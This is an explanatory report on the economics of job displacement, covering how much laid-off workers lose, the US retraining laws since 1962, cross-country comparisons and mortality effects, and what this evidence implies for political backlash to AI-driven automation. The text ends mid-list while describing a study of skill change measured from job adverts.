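# What the evidence on retraining displaced workers predicts about political backlash to AI automation

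## Displaced workers, retraining and the promise of compensation

Displaced workers are people who lose established jobs because their employer closes, cuts staff or abolishes their post, and not for poor performance. The US government began retraining such workers on a large scale in 1962, when many Americans feared that automation would leave them without work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the subject, and retraining is again among the most common remedies proposed. Since the 1960s, economists have measured how much displaced workers lose and how much of that loss retraining recovers, and political scientists have studied how job losses change votes. Their findings support a prediction about how the public would react if AI displaced workers in large numbers, though nobody knows how many jobs it will eliminate.

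### Who counts as displaced

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. From 2023 to 2025, about 3.3 million "long-tenured" workers, who had held their jobs for at least three years, were displaced, 746,000 more than in the 2021 to 2023 survey period. Another 4.1 million people lost jobs they had held for less time. Among the long-tenured workers, 44.4 percent lost their jobs because their position or shift was abolished, 32.6 percent because of a closure or move, and 22.9 percent because of too little work. Office jobs lost to AI would mostly count as abolished positions, since the employer would stay open.

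Unemployed people have no job and are looking for one, whether they were displaced, quit, were dismissed for bad work or are seeking a first job. Displaced workers are often not unemployed for long. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had another job, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. A former accountant who now works in a shop for two-thirds of the old salary counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can be low even when displacement has done considerable harm.

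An employer can also cut staff by leaving posts empty rather than dismissing anyone. During congressional hearings on automation, the management scholar Walter Buckingham said that the displaced worker was really "the one who is not hired", according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a history of the 1962 training law. He was using "displaced" more broadly than the Bureau, whose count excludes a graduate who never gets a first job and so has no previous wage to lose. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) treats losing a job and never being hired as separate problems, on the ground that losing a job, an income and a standing in the community does a particular kind of harm.

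Some early evidence suggests that AI may affect employment through hiring. Researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems could perform or speed up, which is not a forecast of job loss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), as described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, combined such rankings with records from the payroll company ADP. Employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while exposure made little difference among older workers. Firms would produce this pattern by hiring fewer beginners. If AI affects employment mostly in this way, studies of people who lost stable jobs are an imperfect guide to its effects.

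Studies of displaced workers' earnings mostly use mass layoffs, meaning sudden cuts in a firm's workforce, often of 30 percent or more. An employer who lets two people go may be choosing the weakest two, but a cut that large is unlikely to reflect any one worker's quality. The earnings loss is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the same worker would have earned without the layoff, which researchers estimate from similar workers who stayed. To add up losses over many years, they calculate the present value, a single sum in today's money that discounts later years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $10,000 due in a year counts as about $9,524 now.

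By the cruder measure in the Bureau's survey, about 49 percent of long-tenured workers who lost a full-time job and had found another by January 2026 earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. That comparison leaves out people still without full-time work. It also ignores the raises workers would have received by staying, so someone who matches their old wage may still have an earnings loss.

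### The compensation bargain

Freer trade or a new technology can raise a country's total income and still leave some people poorer. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor illustrated this problem with the repeal of England's Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor argued that an economist could recommend such a reform by showing that the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually be compensated.

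A new technology that brings its owners and customers $100 million and costs the staff it replaces $60 million passes Kaldor's test even if the staff receive nothing. John Hicks, who proposed the same criterion that year, urged economists to spell out which compensation policies would be appropriate, but he did not recommend always paying the losers. Tibor Scitovsky pointed out in 1941 that the test can contradict itself, because when a change brings more of one good and less of another, both the change and its reversal can pass.

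Adjustment policy tries to deliver some of the promised compensation to displaced workers. Equitable Growth gives two motives for it, moral obligation and the wish to head off a political backlash, and both appear in the history of American trade policy. In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade, but the presidential commission he sat on rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy adopted it as a senator and made it part of his 1960 presidential campaign, where it helped win a union endorsement. As president, he argued that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". In 1962 Congress lowered trade barriers and, in the same act, created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme of income support and training for workers who lost jobs to imports and,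 later, to offshoring. TAA has been closed to new workers since 2022.

Kennedy said the emphasis was on adjustment more than assistance. The government would pay some money, but its larger promise was a route into another job, so the bargain came to depend heavily on retraining. Wage insurance, a later and more direct form of compensation, temporarily covers part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one.

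Congress had to vote to lower tariffs, so unions could ask for compensation in return. No such vote comes before a company installs new software, so compensation depends on the employer, a union contract or a law passed afterwards. Some employers did pay in the 1950s. In 1959 the meat packer Armour set up a fund and agreed to finance up to $500,000 for retraining, according to Kremen. These were individual arrangements, and union leaders of the time called on the federal government to do more.

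There is also reason to doubt that promises of compensation are kept. Equitable Growth points out that politicians who want adjustment aid mainly to protect a wider economic agenda may treat the workers as secondary, and that people who have already lost their jobs are in a poor position to organise. Workers have the most bargaining power before the change happens, when few of them know they will need it.

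### The training laws

Fear of automation led to the first large federal training law. US unemployment rose from 3.9 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1960, and after the recessions of the 1950s it stayed above its earlier level even when output recovered. In January 1962, in *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962), Kennedy ranked automation among the country's most important problems and said that the country could not "disregard the human values involved". The Manpower Development and Training Act followed that March. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act*, Kennedy presented the Act as the first in a series of employment programmes. Congress has since replaced it with four successive laws.

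| Law | Year | Whom it served |
|---|---|---|
| Manpower Development and Training Act (MDTA) | 1962 | Congress meant it for workers who had lost jobs to automation, but disadvantaged people soon made up most of the trainees. |
| Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) | 1973 | It served mainly unemployed and low-income people, many of them in temporary public jobs. |
| Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) | 1982 | It concentrated on poor adults and young people, with a separate programme for displaced workers that had no income test. |
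| Workforce Investment Act (WIA) | 1998 | It opened basic job-search help to everyone and kept training for a smaller group, with separate funds for adults, displaced workers and youth. |
| Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) | 2014 | It keeps the same three funds and lets local agencies train people who still have jobs. |

The Manpower Development and Training Act (MDTA) shifted towards disadvantaged workers because the expected job losses from automation "failed to materialize", according to Barnow and Smith's *Employment and Training Programs* (2016). About 1.9 million people enrolled between 1963 and 1972. In an average year, about 126,000 enrollees were economically disadvantaged and 84,000 were displaced.

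Most participants in US public retraining still have low incomes, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs 2025). The program for displaced workers, whom the statutes call "dislocated," draws somewhat older, more experienced people. A laid-off financial analyst would qualify for it, but the most common courses in the retraining system lead to jobs in health care and transportation. The main law is still the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), most of which took effect in 2015. A bill to amend it cleared a House committee in April 2026 on a party-line vote of 19 to 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee* (2026).

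European governments generally spend more. The usual yardstick is public spending on active labour market programmes, which include training, job-search help, hiring subsidies and supported employment, but not unemployment benefits. JILPT's *Public expenditure on labour market programmes as a percentage of GDP* (2026), a Japanese compilation of figures from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gives these shares for 2022:

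| Country | Training (% of GDP) | All active programmes (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Sweden | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Denmark | 0.23 | 1.51 |
| France | 0.35 | 0.84 |

National reporting practices differ, so small gaps mean little, but France's share for training is more than ten times the American share. More than half of the Danish total goes to supported employment and rehabilitation, which has little to do with layoffs. Europe's training effort is not growing, either. Sweden cut its spending from nearly 1 percent of GDP in 1992 to 0.06 percent in 2022, according to a trade union brief that the OECD (2025) published. OECD countries spend an average of 0.41 percent of GDP on active programmes, according to the OECD's *Employment services*.

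### What the prediction depends on

Backlash means political action against a change by people who blame it for their losses or fear it will harm them, such as voting against incumbents, voting for radical parties or demanding restrictions. Worry expressed only in opinion polls does not count, and the term implies nothing about whether the demands are sensible. Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those in charge are running a transition fairly enough for it to continue.

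The argument from past layoffs to a backlash against AI has six links:

1. AI displaces workers.
2. Their losses last.
3. Public help does not repair the losses.
4. The losers, or people who fear losing, blame AI.
5. They act on it politically.
6. Policy can change whether they blame AI and whether they act.

Any of these can fail. In the 1960s, displacement did not occur on the scale that Congress had prepared for. The current evidence is mixed. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) counts 116,175 US job cuts announced from January to August 2026 for which employers cited AI, about 22 percent of all announced cuts and more than for any other reason. These are plans and stated motives, however, and a firm that hired too many people may prefer to cite AI. Brookings contrasts the payroll study of young workers with one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which used the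 government's household survey and found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. That survey has a much smaller sample than the payroll data.

Earnings losses might also fade. About half of the displaced workers who found new full-time jobs had matched their old pay by January 2026, and people whose skills many employers want may recover faster than steelworkers did.

It is hard to establish whether public help repairs the damage, because people who sign up for training differ from those who do not, and the most motivated might have done well anyway. Randomized trials deal with this by assigning people to a programme or a comparison group by lottery, so that the difference between the groups is the programme's effect. Many trials report the average effect across everyone offered a place, including those who never took it up. Jacobs concludes from such evidence that retraining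 deserves scepticism as an answer to AI, but makes a partial exception for sector programmes. In these, trainers work with employers in one high-demand industry, screen applicants and place them in jobs there. Sector programmes have good results, but Jacobs warns that the results may not carry over to other settings, and that a programme can change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

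Displaced workers also may not blame AI for losing their jobs. Those let go in a reorganisation may never learn whether software was the reason, and may blame management, foreign competition or the government. Those who do blame AI may not act together or vote. In 1962, anxiety over automation led to a training act, a much milder outcome than a ban on machines.

If each of the first five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in three. But this understates the chance of a backlash, because fear can substitute for the first three links. Americans in the 1950s partly blamed automation for unemployment, although most expert witnesses before Congress denied that it would do lasting harm. Something similar may be happening now. Brookings attributes a recent rush of policy proposals on AI and work to public anxiety, a "techlash"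 and competition for votes, while economists still disagree about whether AI has displaced many people.

The Brookings scheme sorts the proposals into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" change larger things such as the length of the working week or who shares in the wealth AI produces. Retraining and compensation cover only part of that range. They mainly reach people who have already lost a job, so they may do little to reassure the larger number who still have one but fear losing it.

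## How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

Most studies find that people who lose an established job in a mass layoff still earn roughly 10 to 30 percent less five years later than they otherwise would have. Economists have made these estimates since the early 1990s by following individual workers through tax and insurance records. The range is wide partly because countries and business conditions differ, and partly because researchers disagree about whom to compare the displaced workers with. A government that wants to compensate displaced workers needs these estimates, and they also bear on whether the losses last, the second link in the chain from layoffs to backlash.

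### Measuring the gap

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, set the pattern that later researchers followed. They took the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workers from the state's unemployment insurance records. Employers file these for tax purposes, so they are more accurate than people's memories. The method has four steps:

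1. Find people with long tenure. In Pennsylvania they had worked for the same firm since at least 1974.
2. Among them, identify those who left a firm between 1980 and 1986 when its workforce was at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.
3. Choose a comparison group of equally long-serving workers who stayed with one employer through 1986.
4. Measure the earnings gap between the two groups before and after the layoffs, and subtract the gap that already existed in the 1970s.

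The people who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 illustrate the subtraction. The figures are average annual earnings in 1987 dollars.

| Period | Lost their jobs in late 1981 | Stayed with one employer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The displaced workers already earned $2,804 less than the comparison group in the 1970s, so the layoff accounts only for the growth in the gap, which was about $6,300 in 1982 and $5,200 in 1986. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a much smaller loss, with their 1986 pay only about $500 below its 1981 level. This understates the loss because their pay had already begun to fall by 1981, and because they missed the raises that the comparison group later received. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey doesn't capture either effect.

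To pool people who lost their jobs in different years, economists put the same comparison into an "event-study" equation, which lines everyone up by the time since their layoff instead of by calendar date:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + xᵢₜβ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the earnings of worker i in quarter t, after inflation.
- αᵢ is a constant for each worker. It absorbs everything about the person that does not change, such as schooling or talent.
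- γₜ is a constant for each quarter. It absorbs whatever happened to everyone's pay at that time, such as a recession.
- xᵢₜβ adjusts for age and sex, because pay tends to rise with age and does so differently for men and women.
- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker i left the firm exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. For someone who left at the end of 1981, the variable for k = 4 equals 1 only at the end of 1982. Negative values of k stand for quarters before the layoff. For comparison workers the variable is always 0.
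- δₖ is the average effect of the layoff on earnings k quarters afterwards. Plotted against k, these numbers trace the loss over time.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Interpreting δₖ as the effect of the layoff assumes that, without the layoff, displaced workers' pay would have moved in parallel with the comparison group's. We can't observe this directly, but we can check whether the two groups' pay moved in parallel before the layoff. In Pennsylvania, the pay gap stayed roughly constant until about three years before workers left, then widened as their firms got into difficulty. About half of that widening came from temporary layoffs.

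### The size of the loss

Five years after leaving their jobs, the Pennsylvania workers earned about 25 percent less than they would have without the layoff, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Nearly all of them had found stable jobs within 18 months. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that time out of work could account for at most about a quarter of the total loss. The rest came from lower earnings in the new jobs.

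Losses varied widely by industry. In year five, workers from primary metals, which includes steel, were losing 40 percent of their earlier earnings, and those from wholesale and retail trade were losing 29 percent. The loss was 14 percent in professional, business and entertainment services, and only 3.5 percent in finance, insurance and real estate. These last two groups are the closest the study comes to modern office work, but they include only 203 and 183 people. Place and timing mattered too. A layoff in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was very weak, cost workers 34 percent of their earnings in year five, compared with 19 percent in Philadelphia in 1985.

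Displaced workers in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s had larger losses than those found elsewhere. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, applied the approach of the Pennsylvania study to Connecticut's records and found losses that began at more than 30 percent and were as much as 15 percent after six years. In both states the losses fell mostly on people who claimed unemployment insurance, and Pennsylvania had an unusually high proportion of them.

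In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used nationwide Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They compared these men with workers who kept their jobs through the layoff year and the next two years. In the first year, the men earned 39 percent less than expected if they were laid off in a recession and 25 percent less if they were laid off in an expansion. Between 10 and 20 years later, the losses were still 15 to 20 percent for those laid off in a recession and about 10 percent for the others.

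Davis and von Wachter added up these yearly losses (L₁, L₂ and so on) into a present value, discounting at 5 percent a year:

PV = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

Over 20 years, men lost a total of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Women lost slightly less than men on average, 1.5 years against 1.7. The losses for the first ten years are estimated from the data. The later losses rest on an assumption that the loss shrank at a constant rate, since many of the men had not yet reached year 20.

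Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) estimate in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* that people who lost their jobs in Washington State around the Great Recession earned 16 percent less in the fifth year than they otherwise would have. For a worker who would have kept earning $60,000, that is a loss of $9,600 that year. On Davis and von Wachter's figures, the present value of the same worker's total loss is $84,000 after a layoff in good times and $168,000 after one in bad times. These are equivalent in present value to losing about $6,400 and $12,800 a year, respectively, for 20 years.

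Forecasts about AI therefore depend heavily on the state of the labour market. If companies shed office staff slowly while other employers are hiring, the lower figure is the better guide, and it could be too high. Couch, quoted in UConn Today, said of a later Connecticut study that workers laid off in a period of growth had negligible losses six years later, while those laid off in a recession had losses of 20 percent or more. If AI cuts enough jobs to raise unemployment by itself, the higher figure applies, because displaced workers will be competing with one another for the remaining jobs.

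These losses also fall on a minority of the people who lose their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that workers with as much seniority as those in their sample made up only about 18 percent of US displacements in the early 1980s. Davis and von Wachter point out that employers made about 9 million layoffs per quarter in 2011, and that many, perhaps most, people who lose jobs suffer little financially.

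### The same layoff in seven countries

Published estimates of workers' losses in France run from 16 to 36 percent, depending on how researchers define a layoff and choose the comparison group. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) removes these differences by using one design for seven European countries. The researchers followed workers aged 50 or younger with at least three years' tenure at workplaces with 50 or more employees, and matched each person who lost a job in a mass layoff to a similar person who did not. The table gives the fall in earnings relative to pre-layoff earnings, and how much the layoff reduced the chance of having any paid work in year five.

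| Country | Earnings loss, year 1 (%) | Earnings loss, year 5 (%) | Lower chance of work, year 5 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Sweden | 20 | 11 | 4 |
| France | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 22 | 9 |
| Portugal | 35 | 24 | 17 |
| Italy | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Spain | 46 | 33 | 16 |

When measured with the same method, displaced Italians lost more than twice as much in earnings as displaced Danes, though earlier studies had suggested that the Danes lost more. Most of the difference between northern and southern Europe comes from people who never work again. Between 15 and 25 percent of workers displaced in Spain, Italy and Portugal in 2010 had still not found another job five years later, and women were more likely than men to leave work permanently. Pay in the new jobs varied less, with daily wages in the fifth year about 4 percent lower in Denmark and 17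 percent lower in Spain.

Bertheau and colleagues note that losses are lowest in the countries with the most generous welfare states, such as Denmark and Sweden. They do not claim that generosity is the cause, and seven countries are too few to show whether it is. The Spanish data also begin in 2007, just before a deep slump, which probably makes Spain look worse. Still, the differences between countries are evidence that a layoff does not always lead to large losses. A displaced worker's prospects depend heavily on how easy it is to find another job in their country.

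### How far the criticisms lower the figures

The most damaging criticism of these estimates is about how the studies choose comparison workers. In the Pennsylvania study, these workers stayed with one employer through 1986, and in Lachowska and colleagues' study they stayed with one for seven more years. Such people have unusually secure careers, while an ordinary worker who escapes one layoff may lose their job in the next. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski 2017) used a long-running US household survey and allowed the comparison group to include workers who lost their jobs later. The estimated long-run loss fell from 25 percent to as low as 5 percent. For the worker earning $60,000, that means losing as little as $3,000 a year instead of $15,000. Bertheau and colleagues also found that requiring comparison workers to stay with one employer can double the estimated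 loss.

Jacobson and colleagues deliberately measured the loss against keeping a job indefinitely, which is what many people with long tenure expect. Krolikowski measured the effect of one layoff on someone who would have faced the usual risk of others. His 5 percent reflects the trouble that many similar workers also run into, not a return to secure careers for displaced workers. His comparison is arguably fairer for setting compensation, but Jacobson and colleagues' comparison may be more useful for predicting how people will feel about losing a job they had thought was safe. Davis and von Wachter's approach falls between the two because it requires comparison workers to stay only through the two years after the layoff, so their 1.4 and 2.8 years may also be somewhat high.

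Another criticism is that some people who leave during a mass layoff quit, or would have left soon anyway. Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2018), in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, matched employers' records to a survey that asked workers why they had left. In a 2013 draft, Flaaen and colleagues reported that workers did not describe over 40 percent of the departures that the records would count as displacements that way. Earnings after a mass layoff also differed considerably with the reason people gave. But when the three economists accounted for the increase in all kinds of departures during a mass layoff, their estimates were close to the standard ones.

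Researchers normally leave out of the comparison group anyone who quits or loses their job in a smaller layoff. In a related test, Davis and von Wachter report that putting these people back in lowers the estimated loss by about a quarter. If that applied evenly over the years, the worker on $60,000 would lose $63,000 in good times and $126,000 in bad times. Davis and von Wachter argue that the true loss is closer to the higher estimates. One reason is that they get very similar results when they compare everyone at firms that had mass layoffs with everyone at firms that did not, a check that does not depend on who left or why.

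Employers might also choose their weaker staff for dismissal. Including a constant for each worker accounts for lasting differences in ability, and studying only mass layoffs reduces the remaining bias. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) also allows each worker's pay to grow at its own rate, which slightly raises the estimated losses. It finds that long-serving workers who left firms without a mass layoff recovered their earnings within three to five years, but this group includes people who quit for something better. Workers at a company that uses AI to abolish a few posts at a time would fall into the same group. Davis and von Wachter mention survey-based studies that cover job losers at firms of every kind and still find losses similar to those in administrative records, so workers dismissed in small layoffs may also lose a lot.

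The estimated losses in Pennsylvania are about 20 percent smaller when displaced workers are compared only with colleagues who kept their jobs at the same firm. Those colleagues' pay also fell behind that of workers elsewhere, so the smaller estimate leaves out part of the loss. AI could cause the same problem on a larger scale if it held down pay for everyone in an occupation. Comparing workers who lost their jobs with those who kept them would then understate how much both groups had lost.

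Jacobson and colleagues' estimate of earnings losses in Pennsylvania is probably too low because it leaves out workers with no later recorded earnings. About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's earnings records again. Some were unemployed, while others had moved to another state or become self-employed, and the records cannot distinguish between them. Including them all with zero earnings would have raised the estimated loss from 25 to roughly 40 percent, which is too high because some of them were working. Davis and von Wachter count years with zero earnings, and their national records lose track of far fewer people who move between states.

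### Younger workers

*Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss* (Bartal, Becard and Bertheau, 2024) finds that in the United States, Germany and Brazil, the cost of losing a job falls between people's twenties and thirties and then rises again. Economists had long assumed that the cost rises with age, because older workers earn more and have spent longer acquiring skills that suit one employer. The paper's US estimates use Davis and von Wachter's figures for men, which express the loss as a share of what they would otherwise have earned over the period.

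| Age at layoff | Loss, all years (%) | Loss, recession years (%) | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 9.8 | 22.0 | 20 years |
| 31–40 | 7.7 | 16.0 | 20 years |
| 41–50 | 15.9 | 21.9 | 15 years |
| 51–60 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 10 years |

The shorter periods exaggerate the rise at older ages, because losses are largest in the first years after a layoff and a ten-year window covers mostly those years. The comparison between the two youngest groups avoids this problem and shows a modest difference in normal times and a larger one in recessions. In dollars, both groups lost about $50,000 in 2000 prices, but the younger men had been earning much less.

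Bartal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of working life, calibrated to US wages and unemployment. Pay rises fastest early in a career, so young people who spend time out of work miss their steepest raises and may never catch up. Their next jobs are also less secure, and each further spell of unemployment erodes their skills. Workers over 40 have few raises left to miss, but more of what they know is useless to a new employer, and firms hesitate to hire people close to retirement. In the model, the loss is up to 15 percent for a 25-year-old and 10 percent for a 35-year-old, rising to 25 percent at 55. The figure for 25-year-olds is well above the 9.8 percent in the table, though the model covers only ten years after the layoff and the table covers 20.

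The young people in these US figures had already held a job for three years, so the figures leave out beginners whom firms never hire. But if Bartal and colleagues are right about the early years, a late start could also cost these beginners a lot in earnings, because it too delays the fastest raises.

### Health, children and fear

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to national death records up to 2006 for men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. In the year after a layoff, the death rate of men who lost their jobs was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The effect shrank over time, but after 20 years their annual death rate was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 years less. Men close to retirement were hardly affected.

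Firms might lay off unhealthy workers first, in which case displaced workers would have higher mortality even if job loss did them no harm. Sullivan and von Wachter tested this by comparing whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and the results agreed with their main estimates. They also found that men with larger earnings losses tended to have larger increases in mortality. Lower average earnings could account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 percent, but Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim that the lost earnings caused the deaths.

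Davis and von Wachter call the Pennsylvania estimates a very bad case and expect smaller effects in most other times and places. European results on health are mixed. Death rates rose among displaced workers in Sweden, for up to four years, and in Norway, but not in Finland. Job loss worsened men's mental health in Austria but not in Denmark. Universal health insurance may protect some displaced workers, since Americans often lose their insurance with their job, but it cannot be the whole explanation because Sweden and Norway have it too.

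Davis and von Wachter cite studies in which children did worse at school soon after a parent lost a job, and others in which a lasting fall in a father's earnings reduced his sons' adult earnings. They also cite surveys linking layoffs and unemployment to strokes and heart attacks, but surveys are weaker evidence than death records because respondents may recall their illnesses and job losses selectively.

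Layoffs also frighten people who keep their jobs. Davis and von Wachter found that workers' worries, as measured in surveys, rose and fell closely with the state of the labour market and increased quickly when the economic outlook worsened. In Gallup's polls, fears about jobs and pay jumped after the 2008 financial crisis and were back at the same high level by 2011, two years after the recession officially ended.

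## Why the losses last, and what technology adds

Displaced workers' lasting losses come mainly from lower pay in their new jobs, which economists explain in several ways. The old employer may have paid everyone well, or the worker may have suited that particular job unusually well. Workers also lose their seniority when they change employers, and their occupational skills may be out of date. The cause matters for retraining because a course can teach new skills, such as how to use new software, but can't restore lost seniority.

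### Hours, hourly pay and the value of one particular job

Washington State requires employers to report each worker's hours as well as their earnings. Lachowska and colleagues used these records to separate lost hours from lower hourly pay for 2,690 people who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs around 2008 to 2010. In the first quarter after the layoff, they earned about half of what they otherwise would have, and fewer hours explained roughly three-quarters of that loss. Hours then largely recovered, but hourly pay, which fell by about 12 percent at the layoff, was still about 11 percent lower five years later. By then, fewer hours accounted for 29 percent of the earnings loss and lower hourly pay for 70 percent.

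These figures probably understate the role of hours, because the sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings in the state. Farber (2017), in *Employment, hours, and earnings consequences of job loss*, studied a broader group of job losers and found that most of the cost came from difficulty finding new full-time work. Those who moved from one full-time job to another had fairly small pay cuts. In *How Replaceable Is a Low Wage Job*, Rose and Shem-Tov found that the split between fewer hours and lower hourly wages also depends on the old wage. Full-time workers on $15 an hour or less were earning 13 percent less six years after losing their jobs, mostly because they worked less. Those on $15 to $30 lost a similar share, but mainly through lower hourly wages. Experienced office workers probably resemble the second group more.

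To find out why hourly pay stayed low, Lachowska and colleagues first estimated a standard equation for the wages of the state's whole workforce:

ln wᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + θₜ + uᵢⱼₜ

- ln wᵢⱼₜ is the logarithm of the hourly wage of worker i at employer j in year t. Using logarithms means that small differences can be read as percentages.
- αᵢ is the part of pay that the worker takes from job to job.
- ψⱼ is the employer's premium, the amount by which employer j pays everyone more or less than other employers would.
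- θₜ and uᵢⱼₜ are a constant for each year and an unexplained remainder, much as in the event-study equation.

Researchers can separate the worker's effect on pay from the employer's by tracking people who change jobs. If most people who join a firm get a raise and most who leave take a pay cut, the firm pays a premium.

The equation leaves out the value of a good match between a worker and an employer. Suppose someone whose skills usually earn $30 an hour joins a firm that pays everyone 10 percent extra. We would expect a wage of $33, so if the worker earns $36 year after year, the other $3 is the value of the match. Lachowska and colleagues estimated this value separately, after allowing for the raises that come with long service. They attributed the rest of the fall in hourly pay to direct effects of displacement, such as lost seniority or employers' suspicion of people who have lost a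 job.

For the worker on $60,000, the Washington loss of about $9,600 in the fifth year divides up roughly as follows.

| Source of the loss | Amount in year five |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours | $2,800 |
| Lower employer premium | $1,200 |
| Loss of a good match | $3,800 |
| Direct effects of displacement | $1,700 |

Lower employer premiums explain only 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay, while lost matches explain 57 percent. About 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to employers whose premiums ranked in the same fifth of the state's employers as their old employer's, or in a higher fifth. For the other 30 percent, the lower premium accounted for nearly two-thirds of the pay cut. But even a worker who moved to an employer with the same premium could expect to earn about 16 percent less per hour two years after the layoff.

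Lachowska and colleagues suggest that these workers had stayed with their employers for so long because their matches were unusually good, which also makes the matches hard to replace, even in five years. The economist Robert Hall has pointed out that if a layoff only ends an overly generous wage, the worker loses and the employer gains, but the country is no poorer. Lachowska and colleagues think that much of the loss they measured is also a loss to society, because a good match makes a worker more productive. They accept that some matches may reflect a company's internal pay rules, in which case Hall's point would partly apply, though the worker's pay cut would be just as large.

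### Why employers matter more in Germany

Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, came to a very different conclusion about employers, finding that lower employer premiums explained about three-quarters of the fall in displaced men's daily wages. They used German social security records from 1975 to 2009 to follow West German men who had held their jobs for at least three years, and compared those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff with similar men who had not. After ten years, the displaced men were still earning about 15 percent less. On average they had moved to employers with premiums about 6 percent lower, and they had made up very little of that difference even after 15 years.

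In Germany, the short-term fall in annual earnings also nearly doubles in a downturn, from 13 percent at the peak of the business cycle to 25 percent at the trough. Schmieder and colleagues found that differences in the kinds of workers and firms involved in recession layoffs explain almost none of the increase in wage losses. About half of the increase arises because displaced workers go to lower-paying employers in a recession than in a boom. They also spend about twice as long without work, and the longer they are out of work, the lower their next wage tends to be. Men who immediately found a new job took an initial pay cut of only about 5 percent, most of which later disappeared. German unemployment insurance replaced only about a quarter of displaced workers' lost earnings, mainly because it pays nothing to people who have found a new job at lower pay.

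Some of the difference from Washington arises because most of the German men lost jobs at employers with high premiums and so had more to lose. The German sample includes only workplaces with at least 50 staff, while the Washington sample applies that minimum to the whole firm, which means it includes small branches of large chains. When Schmieder and colleagues gave the German workers the same mix of moves between high-paying and low-paying employers as the Washington workers, the share of the wage loss explained by premiums fell from about 75 to 50 percent. Giving the Washington workers the German mix raised their share from about 15 to just over 30 percent, so a large part of the gap remains either way.

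In Washington, even people who left low-paying employers lost a good deal of pay, which rarely happened in Germany. The depth of the 2008 recession may be one reason. Lachowska and colleagues speculate that Germans may also lose less because many learn their occupation through formal training that other employers recognise. Results from Ohio resemble those from Washington, and results from several other European countries resemble those from Germany, so differences between national labour markets probably explain part of the gap. If formal training does protect German workers' pay, it is mostly training they had long before they lost their jobs.

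New jobs can also be less secure than the old ones. Jarosch's *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss* uses German records to show that one spell of unemployment often leads to another, so a displaced worker may have to start again more than once.

### When an occupation's skills change

Neither study measures directly whether workers' skills have gone out of date. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tried to do so with job adverts. The method has three steps:

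1. Collect almost all the job adverts that US employers post online, and sort them by occupation.
2. Calculate the share of adverts in each occupation that ask for computer or software skills in 2007 and again in 2017. The increase in that share is the measure of technological change.
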